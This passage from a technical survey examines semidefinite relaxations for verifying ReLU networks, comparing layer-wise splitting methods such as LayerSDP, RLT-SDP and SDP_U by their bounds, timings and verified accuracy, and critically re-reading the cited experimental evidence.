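Some interior-point methods avoid the extra equations by keeping the original $m$ equations and working directly with the sparse matrix. They use a Cholesky factorisation that creates no new non-zeros when the pattern is chordal. Zheng and colleagues name the Python package SMCP as one implementation. Batten and colleagues, Xue and colleagues, and Newton and Papachristodoulou all used MOSEK instead.

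Operation counts also leave out rounding errors. LayerSDP as printed sets the constant entry of every block to 1 and also requires these entries to be equal in neighbouring blocks. One of the 20,301 equations per shared layer is therefore redundant, and $H$ is singular unless the solver removes that equation first. An exact redundancy like this is easy to detect, but nearly redundant equations are harder to deal with because they leave $H$ close to singular and make the computed step inaccurate.

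## Timing experiments with and without splitting

To isolate the effect of splitting, an experimenter has to solve the same relaxation once with one large matrix and once with blocks, and keep everything else the same. That includes the constraints, the pruned neurons, the solver and the form in which the software passes the problem to the solver. The form is easier to overlook than the others, but it mattered about as much as the splitting in the experiments by Xue and colleagues, who came closest to this standard.

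The timings date from 2021 to 2023. Xue and colleagues used version 9.3 of the interior-point solver MOSEK, and Newton and Papachristodoulou used version 9.2, so current software may give different times and perhaps different ratios. However, cubic complexity still restricts SDP verifiers to small models, according to *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025).

### Early reports of large speed-ups

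Newton and Papachristodoulou split DeepSDP in 2021 and reported a significant speed-up at the same accuracy. Zheng and colleagues call those results similar to those of a test on handwritten digits, in which splitting cut CPU time by a factor of about 100.

The digit test used a network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. MOSEK solved the network's relaxation with and without SparseCoLO's conversion to smaller blocks. Zheng and colleagues plotted the times from Batten and colleagues' results, but did not name the machine or compare the bounds, which should agree in theory.

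But a hundredfold reduction is far more than a layer-wise split can explain on this network. The undivided matrix has side 913. However many hidden neurons the verifier prunes, one block still has to hold the constant and all 784 inputs, so its side is at least 785. The number of operations on the matrices therefore falls by a factor of at most

$$\left(\frac{913}{785}\right)^3 \approx 1.6.$$

The equations cannot make up the difference, since splitting adds consistency constraints.

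One possible explanation is that SparseCoLO split the input layer as well. If only 20 neurons in each hidden layer remained after pruning, blocks with ten inputs each would reduce the sum of cubed sides by a factor of about 230, even compared with an undivided matrix pruned in the same way. Alternatively, the conversion may have changed the form of the problem as well as the block sizes. Zheng and colleagues do not give the block sizes, so we can't tell which explanation is right. Either way, the result is weak evidence for splitting along the layers.

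### The cart-pole experiments

Xue and colleagues tested DeepSDP on much deeper networks. They trained two small ReLU networks to simulate the cart and pole, and chained copies of each to cover several 0.05-second time steps. The state consists of the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity.

Cart40 has four hidden layers of 40 neurons, and Cart10 has five hidden layers of 10 neurons. Chaining 30 copies of Cart40 to model 30 steps, or 1.5 seconds of motion, gives a network with 120 hidden layers. In each run, the cart starts between 2.0 and 2.2 metres along the track, moving at 1.0 to 1.2 metres per second, and the other two state variables also start in small intervals. The solver then searches for the lowest upper bound it can prove on the cart's final position.

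All versions used the same ReLU constraints, which were the usual ones, and the same interval bounds on each neuron and on the output. Xue and colleagues left out the inequalities that couple arbitrary pairs of neurons, so the unsplit and split programs are equivalent apart from any loss in the second decomposition. They ran MOSEK on a server with 80 cores and 692 GB of memory.

On Cart10, both Chordal-DeepSDP and Chordal-DeepSDP-2 were significantly faster than DeepSDP, and Chordal-DeepSDP-2 was the fastest. Xue and colleagues plotted the runtimes as curves, and DeepSDP's stops at seven steps because it often ran out of memory at eight, where the matrix has side 405. On Cart40, DeepSDP sometimes ran out of memory after only three steps, where they give the matrix's side as 484, or 485 with the constant. Neither split version lost any accuracy in the experiments.

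The results so far appear to clearly favor splitting, though the memory failures are odd, as Xue and colleagues remark. A 485 × 485 matrix takes up less than 2 MB, and their server had several hundred thousand times as much memory.

### Dualising the undivided problem

Xue and colleagues used Dualization.jl to give MOSEK the dual of the undivided DeepSDP, which often made DeepSDP more than ten times faster and changed the ranking. On Cart40, the dualised DeepSDP was more than three times faster than Chordal-DeepSDP, consistently enough that they left Chordal-DeepSDP out of the plot for up to 30 steps. Chordal-DeepSDP-2 still scaled best with depth, but the dualised DeepSDP was faster on sufficiently shallow networks.

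Xue and colleagues suspect that the dualised problem happens to suit MOSEK's internal heuristics. The number of equations may be a more concrete explanation, since the original form has one for every matrix entry, while the dual has only one per multiplier.

The table gives the counts for Cart40, assuming four multipliers per hidden neuron (three for the ReLU and one for the interval) and no further splitting of the last piece of Chordal-DeepSDP-2.

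| Steps | Matrix side | DeepSDP | Chordal-DeepSDP | Chordal-DeepSDP-2 | DeepSDP, dualised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 485 | 117,855 | 44,255 | 31,455 | about 1,900 |
| 10 | 1,605 | 1,288,815 | 157,935 | 100,335 | about 6,400 |
| 30 | 4,805 | 11,546,415 | 482,735 | 297,135 | about 19,200 |

These counts also partly explain the memory failures. At three steps, the Schur complement system for 117,855 equations takes about 56 GB if it is dense and the solver stores half of it. For 1,900 equations it takes about 14 MB. Since 56 GB is still well below 692 GB, either MOSEK needed a lot of extra working space or something other than the equations contributed. Still, the side length of the matrix is a poor guide to how large this problem is for the solver.

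If the equations are the cause, the comparison between DeepSDP and Chordal-DeepSDP mixes two effects, because splitting both shrinks the matrices and removes most of the equations that the awkward form created. At three steps it leaves 2.7 times fewer equations, which alone would make factorising a dense system about 19 times faster. Dualising removes far more equations without splitting anything, so the speed-up over the original DeepSDP doesn't measure the benefit of splitting itself.

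Separating the effect of splitting from that of dualising would take four timings, for the undivided and the split problem, each with and without dualisation. Xue and colleagues report dualised times only for DeepSDP. Their most informative comparison is between dualised DeepSDP and Chordal-DeepSDP-2 on deep networks, where the split problem is solved faster even though the undivided problem is in its better form.

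Chordal-DeepSDP-2 is faster despite having about 15 times as many equations. In the dualised DeepSDP, all the equations involve the same large matrix, so nearly every pair of them can produce a non-zero entry in the Schur complement system. In Chordal-DeepSDP-2, most pairs of equations share no block, so their entries are zero. If the solver uses these zeros, its work per step grows roughly in proportion to the depth, whereas for the undivided problem it grows at least with the cube of the depth. The split version should then be slower on shallow networks and faster on deep ones, which matches the measured times.

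Chordal-DeepSDP's poor timing result is also weaker evidence against splitting in general than it appears, because each of the method's blocks contains a copy of the last hidden layer that a bound on the cart's final position does not need. Chordal-DeepSDP-2 removes most of these copies, so its split is much closer to the one suited to this property.

The speed-up that Newton and Papachristodoulou reported in 2021 is open to the same doubt, because they also used DeepSDP as the baseline. Part of the speed-up may have come from the form in which the solver received the problem, unless their software already passed DeepSDP to the solver in its better form.

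### Splitting certificates of higher degree

Newton and Papachristodoulou later applied layer-wise splitting to a more general kind of proof, in which the multipliers can be polynomials instead of numbers. Let $f(x_0)$ be the network's output, and suppose that we want to prove $c^\top f(x_0) \le B$. The proof is an identity

$$B - c^\top f(x_0) = \sigma_0 + \sum_i s_i g_i + \sum_j t_j h_j,$$

where $g_i \ge 0$ and $h_j = 0$ are known facts about the inputs and the activations. The polynomials $\sigma_0$ and $s_i$ must be sums of squares, and the $t_j$ can be any polynomials. On a real forward pass, every term on the right is zero or positive, so the bound holds. If the multipliers $s_i$ and $t_j$ are all constants, this is the same kind of proof that DeepSDP looks for. Multipliers of higher degree can prove tighter bounds.

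A polynomial is a sum of squares exactly when we can write it as $m^\top Q m$, where $m$ is a vector of monomials and $Q$ is PSD. Searching for a proof is therefore still an SDP, but the matrices grow quickly with the degree. A network with two inputs and five hidden layers of eight neurons has 42 variables, which give 43 monomials of degree at most one, including the constant, and 946 of degree at most two. A single pair of hidden layers gives 17 and 153. This makes splitting even more attractive for these proofs, but it is no longer always exact.

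With constant multipliers, each product of two neurons corresponds to one position in $Q$ (and its mirror image). If the expression lacks the product, that entry must be zero, and the decomposition theorem applies. At higher degrees, the same monomial can come from several positions. For example, $xyz$ is the product of $x$ and $yz$, and also of $xy$ and $z$. If $xyz$ is absent, the corresponding entries only have to sum to zero, and a proof may need them to be non-zero.

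The following polynomial shows what can go wrong. Let $x$, $y$ and $z$ stand for one neuron each from three consecutive layers, and let

$$F = 1 + 2x + (1+y^2)x^2 + 2yz + (1+y^2)z^2.$$

No term contains both $x$ and $z$. If the squares can use all three variables, then

$$F = (1 + x + yz)^2 + (xy - z)^2,$$

which proves that $F \ge 0$. Expanding the squares gives $2xyz$ and $-2xyz$, which cancel.

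A layer-wise proof has to write $F$ as the sum of a nonnegative polynomial in $x$ and $y$ and a nonnegative polynomial in $y$ and $z$. The terms containing $x$ or $z$ can go in only one of the two. All we can choose is how to divide the constant 1 into a polynomial $a(y)$ for one piece and $1 - a(y)$ for the other. Minimising the pieces over $x$ and $z$ gives the conditions

$$a(y) \ge \frac{1}{1+y^2} \quad \text{and} \quad 1 - a(y) \ge \frac{y^2}{1+y^2}.$$

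The right-hand sides add up to exactly 1, so both conditions hold only if $a(y) = 1/(1+y^2)$. This is not a polynomial, and therefore no layer-wise proof of any degree shows that $F \ge 0$. The best that one can prove is $F \ge -1$, from

$$F + 1 = \big[(1+x)^2 + x^2y^2\big] + \big[(1+yz)^2 + z^2\big].$$

The loss is smaller if $y$ has a bounded range, as neurons do in verification problems. Suppose $-1 \le y \le 1$. Then $a(y)$ only needs to approximate $1/(1+y^2)$ on that interval. If $a$ has degree $2d$, the best layer-wise bound is $F \ge -\delta$ with

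$$\delta = \tfrac12\,(3 - 2\sqrt2)^d.$$

This gives a loss of $0.5$ for a constant $a$, about $0.086$ for degree two and about $0.015$ for degree four. We can make the loss as small as we like by raising the degree, but it stays above zero at any fixed degree.

Newton and Papachristodoulou acknowledge that some sparse certificates are conservative. Their software can also lose tightness because it exploits term sparsity, leaving out monomials that seem unnecessary. A certificate may exist with the full set of monomials but not with the reduced set. In some special cases, there is no loss. *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification* uses a graph to describe which undecided ReLUs share inputs in a network with one hidden layer. Its tightness result applies to graphs that are matchings, in which no two edges share a vertex.

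### Times and bounds for polynomial certificates

Newton and Papachristodoulou compared their split method, NNSparsePsatz, with an undivided counterpart, NNPsatz, on a four-core machine with 16 GB of memory. The networks had random weights drawn from a Gaussian distribution. MOSEK solved both sets of problems, but the Julia package TSSOS prepared the split ones and the MATLAB package SOSTOOLS prepared the undivided ones. This difference is hard to dismiss after the cart-pole results.

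In the 2022 preprint, Newton and Papachristodoulou made networks deeper or wider until the solve time passed 1,000 seconds. With constant multipliers and two neurons per layer, NNSparsePsatz scaled significantly better than NNPsatz for ReLU, sigmoid and tanh networks, and better than DeepSDP for ReLU networks. In networks with 100 layers, NNPsatz passed the time limit after only two neurons per layer. Such networks are close to ideal for splitting because, with one input and two neurons in each of 100 layers, it replaces a 202 × 202 matrix with blocks no larger than 5 × 5.

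The results were less favourable with quadratic multipliers. On ReLU networks with two neurons per layer, NNSparsePsatz scaled better than NNPsatz but worse than DeepSDP. With eight neurons per layer, it scaled poorly.

The 2023 published version also gives solve times in seconds for three networks, each with two inputs and two outputs. The last two columns are for two verifiers that do not solve SDPs, α-β-CROWN, which won a 2022 verification competition, and DeepPoly, which is fast but looser.

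| Network | Split, constant multipliers | Split, quadratic multipliers | LayerSDP | DeepSDP | α-β-CROWN | DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, 5 layers of 8 | 3.3 | 688 | 15.5 | 3.9 | 4.7 | 0.02 |
| Sigmoid, 5 layers of 25 | 71.0 | too expensive | – | – | 38.9 | 0.05 |
| Tanh, 12 layers of 5 | 2.0 | 462 | – | – | 208 | 0.2 |

On the ReLU network, NNSparsePsatz with constant multipliers, LayerSDP and DeepSDP all gave the same bounds, so their times are easy to compare. NNSparsePsatz was only 15% faster than DeepSDP, which does not split the matrix, and LayerSDP took four times as long as DeepSDP. The full matrix is only 43 × 43, so splitting it into smaller blocks can save little time. Fixed overheads and differences between the software packages could easily account for the remaining differences in time.

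Quadratic multipliers took about 200 times as long as constant ones on the ReLU network, but they brought the bounds close to the true range of the outputs. Newton and Papachristodoulou found the same pattern in the preprint, on a network with eight layers of eight neurons. On the sigmoid network, constant multipliers already gave tighter bounds than α-β-CROWN and DeepPoly. Quadratic multipliers required too much computation there, probably because two layers of 25 neurons have 1,326 monomials of degree at most two, compared with 153 for two layers of eight.

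Newton and Papachristodoulou compared the split bounds with the true outputs. They did not solve the undivided problem with quadratic multipliers as well, so these experiments don't measure how much tightness the split loses at a fixed degree. On the ReLU network the bounds were near-optimal, so the loss there must have been small. It is unclear how far this applies to trained networks, because random weights can make the problem unusually easy. In the preprint, for example, the output of a sigmoid network with ten layers of fifty neurons converged to a single point. Newton and Papachristodoulou list tests on real networks as future work.

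## Benchmarks on image classifiers

Benchmarks for whole verifiers mostly use image classifiers and report verified accuracy and time per image. Verified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust at a given radius $\varepsilon$. An exact decomposition leaves the bound unchanged, so it can raise verified accuracy only if the undivided problem is too large to solve. It can save time, but the benchmarks don't isolate this effect because the verifiers also differ in their cuts, their bounds on the neurons and how many neurons they keep.

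### The LayerSDP experiments

Batten and colleagues compared LayerSDP with other methods on networks trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They used the first 100 test images and skipped any that the network misclassified. To get an upper limit on verified accuracy, they attacked the images with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly adjusts the pixels to shrink the correct class's lead. If the attack succeeds, no valid proof of robustness exists for that image.

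The table gives verified accuracy and average solver time per image. LayerSDP and FastSDP are the same program when the network has one hidden layer.

| Network | Hidden layers | $\varepsilon$ | PGD limit | LayerSDP | FastSDP | SDP-IP | LP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP-LP | 1 | 0.1 | 80% | 80%, 12 s | same | 80%, 2,453 s | 79% |
| MLP-SDP | 1 | 0.1 | 84% | 84%, 3,392 s | same | 80%, 17,726 s | 35% |
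| MLP-Adv | 3 | 0.1 | 94% | 91%, 160 s | 72%, 81 s | 82%, 3,974 s | 65% |
| 6×100 | 5 | 0.026 | 91% | 75%, 545 s | 24%, 31 s | –, 2,456 s | 21% |
| 9×100 | 8 | 0.026 | 86% | 35%, 470 s | 18%, 39 s | –, 2,386 s | 18% |
| 6×200 | 5 | 0.015 | 96% | 92%, 2,133 s | 33%, 89 s | –, 16,030 s | 30% |
| 9×200 | 8 | 0.015 | 91% | 42%, 1,874 s | 27%, 131 s | –, 19,698 s | 27% |

MLP-Adv, the adversarially trained classifier of Raghunathan and colleagues, has a lifted matrix of side 1,135. Lan and colleagues explain that the first number in names such as 9×200 is one more than the number of hidden layers. The 9×200 network therefore has eight hidden layers, not the nine assumed in the operation counts above, and splitting lowers the sum of cubes by a factor of about 10 instead of 12.

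The SDP-IP columns are weaker evidence than the others. Batten and colleagues averaged the times over only three images and copied the accuracies from Raghunathan and colleagues, who had no results for the four deeper networks.

LayerSDP's accuracy falls sharply with depth, from 92% on 6×200 to 42% on 9×200, although the PGD limit barely changes. Earlier results for kPoly and OptC2V, two linear methods that relax several neurons or inputs jointly, were slightly higher on the deeper networks, reaching 38% on 9×100 and 53% on 9×200. The undivided semidefinite program is also loose, so splitting it does not fix the problem.

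In a separate test on a network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, SDP-IP verified fewer images than the LP at radii of 0.03, 0.035 and 0.04. SDP-IP's looseness on stable neurons, shown in the one-neuron-per-layer example, therefore also affects results on trained networks. Zheng and colleagues attribute the hundredfold speed-up in this test to exploiting sparsity, but Batten and colleagues attribute it to pruning and splitting combined.

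### A speed-up with nothing to split

LayerSDP was between 4.5 and 203 times faster than SDP-IP on the seven networks in the table. The largest speedup was on MLP-LP, which has one hidden layer. Its only layer-wise block contains the constant, the inputs and that layer, so the block is the whole matrix. The same is true of MLP-SDP, where LayerSDP was five times faster. Layer-wise splitting therefore contributed nothing on either network, and these gains must come from pruning and implementation.

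Pruning removes neurons that are always off. The linear cuts force the entry $P[x]$ of such a neuron to zero. With a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of $u$, its interval constraint becomes

$$P[x^2] \le u\,P[x] = 0.$$

If a diagonal entry of a PSD matrix is zero, every other entry in its row and column is also zero, so deleting that row and column changes nothing. Batten and colleagues point out that one could also prune the network before running SDP-IP, but that Raghunathan and colleagues had not done so.

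Pruning would also explain why MLP-LP gained so much more than MLP-SDP. The LP is exact for stable neurons, and of the images that survived the attack, it verified almost all on MLP-LP but fewer than half on MLP-SDP. MLP-LP therefore probably has few unstable neurons and perhaps many that are always off. However, pruning leaves all 784 inputs in the matrix, so SparseCoLO may have split the input layer here too, as it may have in the 64-neuron test.

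On the four deeper networks there is something to split, and the measured speed-ups are close to what the block sizes predict:

| Network | Sum of cubes falls by | Measured speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 6×100 | 2.9 times | 4.5 times |
| 9×100 | 5.3 times | 5.1 times |
| 6×200 | 4.7 times | 7.5 times |
| 9×200 | 9.6 times | 10.5 times |

The match may be a coincidence, since the prediction ignores both pruning and the consistency constraints. Removing half the hidden neurons from the undivided 9×200 program would cut the work per interior-point step about fivefold according to the formula, even after adding the linear cuts. Batten and colleagues do not report how many neurons they removed, so we can't tell how much of the measured speed-up came from pruning and how much from decomposition.

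In *Iteratively Enhanced Semidefinite Relaxations for Efficient Neural Network Verification*, Lan, Zheng and Lomuscio later timed both methods on colour images, using a network with 3,072 inputs and two hidden layers of 20 neurons. The undivided matrix has side 3,113, and the largest layer-wise block has side at least 3,073, even after pruning. LayerSDP was still about twice as fast, taking 3,663 seconds against 7,804. A factor of two in these benchmarks may therefore have nothing to do with matrix size.

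### Dropping the consistency constraints

Comparing LayerSDP with FastSDP is better controlled. Both have the same layer-wise blocks and linear cuts, but FastSDP does not require neighbouring blocks to have the same values for products of neurons. Removing this requirement cut the time on 6×200 from 2,133 to 89 seconds, so LayerSDP spends most of its time on the consistency constraints, as expected from the operation counts.

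It also cut verified accuracy from 92% to 33%, compared with 30% for the LP. On 9×100 and 9×200, FastSDP verified exactly as many images as the LP. Nearly all of LayerSDP's advantage over the LP on the deeper networks therefore depends on the constraints that make splitting computationally demanding.

Undivided SDP-IP verifies more images than FastSDP on these networks, although it lacks the linear cuts. Lan and colleagues verified 52% of the images with it on 6×100, 22% on 9×100 and 76% on 6×200, compared with 24%, 18% and 33% for FastSDP. The two methods ranked the same way on the small network with two identical neurons.

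The 24-fold speed-up on 6×200 may slightly overstate how much computation the constraints add. LayerSDP and SDP-IP both took less time per image on 9×100 than on the shallower 6×100, possibly because the verifier moves on to the next image as soon as it fails to rule out one rival class. If so, a looser relaxation would also finish sooner. FastSDP would still have solved nine SDPs for each image it verified and at least one for each of the others, so early stopping could account for a factor of at most about 2.5.

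### Spending the saved time on tighter cuts

RLT-SDP, the relaxation by Lan and colleagues (2022), adds products of linear inequalities to LayerSDP. The initials stand for the reformulation-linearisation technique. Take a neuron $x$ with bounds $l \le x \le u$ and a neuron $y$ in the next layer with bounds $l' \le y \le u'$. Then

$$(y - l')(x - l) \ge 0, \qquad (y - l')(x - u) \le 0, \qquad (y - u')(x - l) \le 0.$$

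The only product of neurons in these inequalities is $xy$, so each cut fits inside one block and the consistency constraints do not change. The cuts are useful because the PSD condition keeps the entries for squares from being too small but does little to keep the entries for products close to values the neurons could actually produce.

*A Sequential Framework Towards an Exact SDP Verification of Neural Networks* (2020) proves that a cut that amounts to squaring the inequality $x \ge Wx' + b$ does not tighten the bound. A PSD matrix already makes every such square nonnegative, so the cut only lengthens the computation.

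Even two layers of 100 neurons have 30,000 useful cuts between them. Lan and colleagues ranked these cuts by the size of the weight connecting the two neurons. In the image benchmark, they added the first 10% and raised this to 20% if the image was still undecided. In earlier tests on small random networks, the first 20% had given most of the improvement.

Their results separate the effect of the cuts from that of tighter bounds on the neurons. They ran LayerSDP and RLT-SDP with bounds from interval arithmetic, and again with bounds from symbolic interval propagation, which carries linear expressions through the network and so loses less precision when neurons vary together. The table gives verified accuracy.

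| Network | LayerSDP, interval | LayerSDP, symbolic | RLT-SDP, interval | RLT-SDP, symbolic | PGD limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP-Adv | 80% | 91% | 88% | 94% | 94% |
| MLP-SDP | 80% | 84% | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| 6×100 | 60% | 75% | 82% | 90% | 91% |
| 9×100 | 22% | 35% | 56% | 70% | 86% |

On 9×100, the cuts add about 35 percentage points with either kind of bounds, and better bounds add about 13. For MLP-Adv, the table also changes the meaning of an earlier comparison. LayerSDP's 91% looked much better than SDP-IP's 82%, but Raghunathan and colleagues had used interval arithmetic, and with interval arithmetic LayerSDP reaches only 80%. So its lead on this network came from better bounds. (LayerSDP can't be looser than SDP-IP with the same bounds. The remaining two points probably reflect the samples, 100 images for one and 1,000 for the other.)

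On five images, RLT-SDP took between 1.1 and 2.5 times as long as LayerSDP. Lan and colleagues solved both without SparseCoLO, which makes the comparison fair but the times much longer than those of Batten and colleagues. On 9×100, for example, LayerSDP took 7,119 seconds per image in Lan and colleagues' experiments, 470 in Batten and colleagues' and 446 in the later paper on iterative enhancement. The three papers used different computers, bounds and numbers of images, so only ratios within a paper are very informative.

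RLT-SDP also verified 82% and 26% of the images on two networks with seven hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, where the PGD limits were 89% and 26%. SDP-IP could not verify any image on either network. Plain interval propagation had already verified 80% on the first network, because the training method had made both networks easy to bound. The improvement from 0% to 82% reported in the abstract is relative to the LP.

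Pruning was essential at this size. Without it, each pair of neighbouring blocks would share a layer of 1,024 neurons and need 525,825 consistency equations. These equations would form a dense group in the Schur complement system, and storing half of that group would take about 1.1 TB, but the computer had only 128 GB of memory.

### Iterating and branching

The iterative method, IterSDP, tightens LayerSDP by solving a sequence of SDPs of about the same size. A feasible block is a weighted average of rank-one matrices, and the margin $c^\top x_L$ can differ from one of these matrices to the next. LayerSDP minimises the average margin and ignores the spread. IterSDP takes a target $\delta$, which is initially LayerSDP's bound, and minimises

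$$J = P\big[(c^\top x_L - \delta)^2\big]$$

over the feasible matrices whose average margin is at least $\delta$. The full objective has further terms, but they vanish on every real forward pass.

Let $t$ be the true minimum of the margin and let $J^\star$ be the smallest value of $J$. The forward pass with margin $t$ gives a feasible matrix with $J = (t - \delta)^2$, so $J^\star \le (t-\delta)^2$ and

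$$\delta + \sqrt{J^\star} \le t.$$

The left-hand side is therefore a valid lower bound, and it is better than $\delta$ whenever $J^\star > 0$. IterSDP uses this bound as the new target and repeats the step until the bound is positive or stops improving.

Lan, Brückner and Lomuscio, in *A Semidefinite Relaxation Based Branch-and-Bound Method for Tight Neural Network Verification*, divide the problem into cases instead. They show that the quadratic form in each ReLU equation has at most one negative eigenvalue. Let $t$ now be the combination of neurons given by the corresponding eigenvector, and let $s$ be the value that the matrix assigns to $t^2$. The PSD condition ensures that $s \ge t^2$, but $s$ can be too large. If $t$ lies between $l$ and $u$, the inequality

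$$s \le (l+u)\,t - lu$$

limits the excess to at most $(u-l)^2/4$. The method, BaBSDP, then cuts the interval in half and solves an SDP for each half, which reduces the largest possible excess to a quarter. All the neurons in a ReLU equation lie in two adjacent layers, so these constraints also fit inside the blocks.

The table compares the verified accuracies. All four columns use symbolic bounds, although not necessarily from the same software.

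| Network | LayerSDP | IterSDP | BaBSDP | RLT-SDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP-Adv | 91% | 92% | 92% | 94% |
| 6×100 | 75% | 83% | 80% | 90% |
| 9×100 | 35% | 47% | 47% | 70% |
| 6×200 | 92% | 94% | 93% | – |

IterSDP took 1.2 to 2.7 times as long as LayerSDP, and BaBSDP at most 1.5 times as long. Neither paper includes RLT-SDP in its results table. Lan and colleagues argue that IterSDP always gives a tighter bound than RLT-SDP because one can add the RLT cuts to it. But they ran it without those cuts, and it verified far fewer images on 9×100 than RLT-SDP had.

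### One program for all rival classes

All of these verifiers solve a separate SDP for each rival class, or 99 per image for a classifier with 100 classes. *Fast SDP certification of neural networks* (Boyer, Rambour and colleagues, 2026) combines them into a single SDP.

Let $s_y$ be the score of the correct class and $s_j$ the score of rival $j$, each a linear function of the last hidden layer. Boyer and colleagues add a variable $\beta_j$ for every rival and minimise

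$$s_y - \sum_j \beta_j s_j \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j \beta_j = 1, \quad \beta_j \in \{0, 1\}.$$

Exactly one $\beta_j$ equals 1, and the minimization assigns it to the strongest rival class. The result is therefore the smallest of the minima that solving for each rival separately would give. If it is nonnegative, no rival can score higher than the correct class. Before solving, a rival is dropped if its highest possible score is no greater than another rival's lowest.

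The objective multiplies $\beta_j$ by neurons in layer $L$, so the last block must now hold $(1, x_{L-1}, x_L, \beta)$, while the other blocks stay the same. With 100 classes, the last block gains up to 99 rows, and the number of SDPs per image falls from 99 to 1.

In the relaxation, the $\beta_j$ can be fractional, so a solution can mix several rivals. With otherwise identical constraints, the combined bound is never better than the worst of the separate bounds. If we take the optimal blocks for the worst rival and extend the last one by setting that rival's $\beta_j$ to 1 and the others to 0, we get a feasible point of the combined program with the same value. Merging the classes by itself can therefore remove images from the verified set but never add any.

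Boyer and colleagues make two changes that can make up for this. They add inequalities, absent from the separate programs, that require the selected rival to have the highest score among the rivals. They also include a larger share of the RLT cuts, which is practical because there is only one program to solve. They used all the cuts on two networks and 60% on the third, compared with 10% in their version of RLT-SDP.

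### Removing neurons that are always on

Boyer and colleagues also prune neurons that are always active. Such a neuron equals $Wx' + b$, where $x'$ is the previous layer, so this expression can replace it everywhere.

In an undivided matrix, the substitution never loosens the bound and can tighten it. In the earlier network with two identical neurons, $a$ and $b$ both equal $x_0$ and are always on. Substituting $x_0$ for both turns $x_2 = \max(a - b, 0)$ into $x_2 = 0$, and the bound becomes the exact value, $\tfrac38$. LayerSDP gave only $\tfrac18$ for this network because it doesn't force $a$ and $b$ to agree with $x_0$ in every product.

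In a split matrix, substitution can remove products that the remaining constraints need. Take an input $x_0$ between $-1$ and $1$ and the layers

$$x_1 = \max(x_0 + 1,\, 0), \qquad x_2 = \max(x_1 - 1,\, 0).$$

The neuron $x_1$ is always on and equals $x_0 + 1$. The ReLU equation for $x_2$ is $x_2^2 = x_1x_2 - x_2$, and after the substitution it reads

$$x_2^2 = x_0x_2.$$

The second block contained the product $x_1x_2$, but neither block contains $x_0x_2$, which involves layers 0 and 2, so pruning has had the same effect as adding a skip connection.

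Larger blocks would keep the equation exact. Boyer and colleagues keep the small blocks and replace the missing product with linear bounds, known as McCormick inequalities. If $l \le x_0 \le u$ and $0 \le x_2 \le U$, they are

$$\begin{aligned}
\max(l\,x_2,\;\; u\,x_2 + U x_0 - uU) \;&\le\; x_0x_2, \\
x_0x_2 \;&\le\; \min(u\,x_2,\;\; l\,x_2 + U x_0 - lU).
\end{aligned}$$

The paper prints the upper and lower bounds in swapped positions, presumably by mistake, since the printed version would exclude real forward passes. In the example, the equation $x_2^2 = x_0x_2$ becomes four inequalities. One of them, $x_2^2 \le x_2$, is the interval constraint that the relaxation already had.

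The bounds can be wrong by as much as $(u-l)U/4$, so the loss is small only if the neurons have narrow ranges. An active neuron may also depend on active neurons in earlier layers, and repeated substitution then creates products that span several layers. Each missing product has two lower and two upper bounds, and the number of possible combinations grows exponentially. Boyer and colleagues use four inequalities per neuron and keep the active neurons of the last hidden layer because these appear in the objective.

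### Results for the combined program

Boyer and colleagues tested their full method, SDP$_U$, on retrained versions of 9×100 and 9×200, using 100 MNIST training images, and on a network for CIFAR-100, a collection of small colour photographs in 100 classes. All SDP methods used the MOSEK solver on a 64-core processor. The table gives the number of images proved robust out of those classified correctly, and the mean time per image over all rivals.

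| Network | SDP$_U$ | RLT-SDP, 10% of cuts | LayerSDP | SDP-IP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9×100 | 25 of 96, 5,896 s | 41 of 96, 3,699 s | 41 of 96, 559 s | –, 6,717 s |
| 9×200 | 71 of 100, 5,054 s | 56 of 100, 12,184 s | 56 of 100, 906 s | –, 48,817 s |
| CIFAR-100 | 121 of 139, 2,091 s | –, 92,776 s | –, 72,136 s | failed |

SDP$_U$ was slower than LayerSDP on both digit networks, despite the significant speed-up claimed in the abstract. On 9×100, it took ten times as long and verified 16 fewer images. On 9×200, it took over five times as long but verified 15 more. The gain on 9×200 must come from the additional cuts and inequalities or from substituting active neurons, since merging the classes can't tighten the bound.

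RLT-SDP verified the same number of images as LayerSDP on both digit networks. This is hard to reconcile with the large gains Lan and colleagues found on 9×100, although they used up to 20% of the cuts and a different copy of the network. Boyer and colleagues used only 10% of the cuts, which may be too few to help much.

The case for SDP$_U$ therefore depends on the CIFAR-100 network, where it was about 34 times faster than LayerSDP. The LayerSDP and RLT-SDP times for this network come from a single image, so the exact ratio is unreliable, but a large difference is plausible because these methods solve up to 99 SDPs per image. The network classified only 139 of 1,000 images correctly.

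Boyer and colleagues examined active-neuron pruning separately. Pruning cut RLT-SDP's time by more than half, and LayerSDP's by more than 40% when active neurons outnumbered unstable ones by more than two to one. It also lowered the bounds, though less when a larger share of the neurons was stable. On 9×100, pruning reduced the number of verified images most for SDP$_U$, which may partly explain its poor result on that network. They tested this on only ten images because SDP$_U$ was so slow without pruning.

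Boyer and colleagues also combined three image collections into one with 67 classes and trained networks on subsets of 5, 20 and 50 classes and on all 67. As the number of classes grew, SDP$_U$'s time stayed roughly constant, while RLT-SDP's rose steeply. LayerSDP's time should grow roughly linearly, because each additional class adds one SDP of about the same size, although they describe the growth as exponential. On the CIFAR-100 image, LayerSDP took 72,136 seconds, or about 12 minutes for each of the 99 rival classes.

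## Evidence from a second problem: bounding Lipschitz constants

The Lipschitz constant of a network $f$ is the smallest number $K$ such that

$$\|f(x) - f(y)\| \le K\,\|x - y\| \quad \text{for all inputs } x \text{ and } y,$$

where both norms are Euclidean. It measures how strongly the output can react to a change in the input. Computing it exactly is NP-hard, so in practice one looks for a good upper bound. The simplest is the product of the largest singular values of the weight matrices, but this is often far too high for deep networks.

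Any upper bound $K$ on the Lipschitz constant gives a robustness guarantee. If the input moves by at most $r$, the gap between two class scores changes by at most $\sqrt2\,Kr$, so an image whose correct class leads by more than that is still classified correctly. The same $K$ works for every image, radius and competing class, whereas direct verification needs a separate calculation for each.

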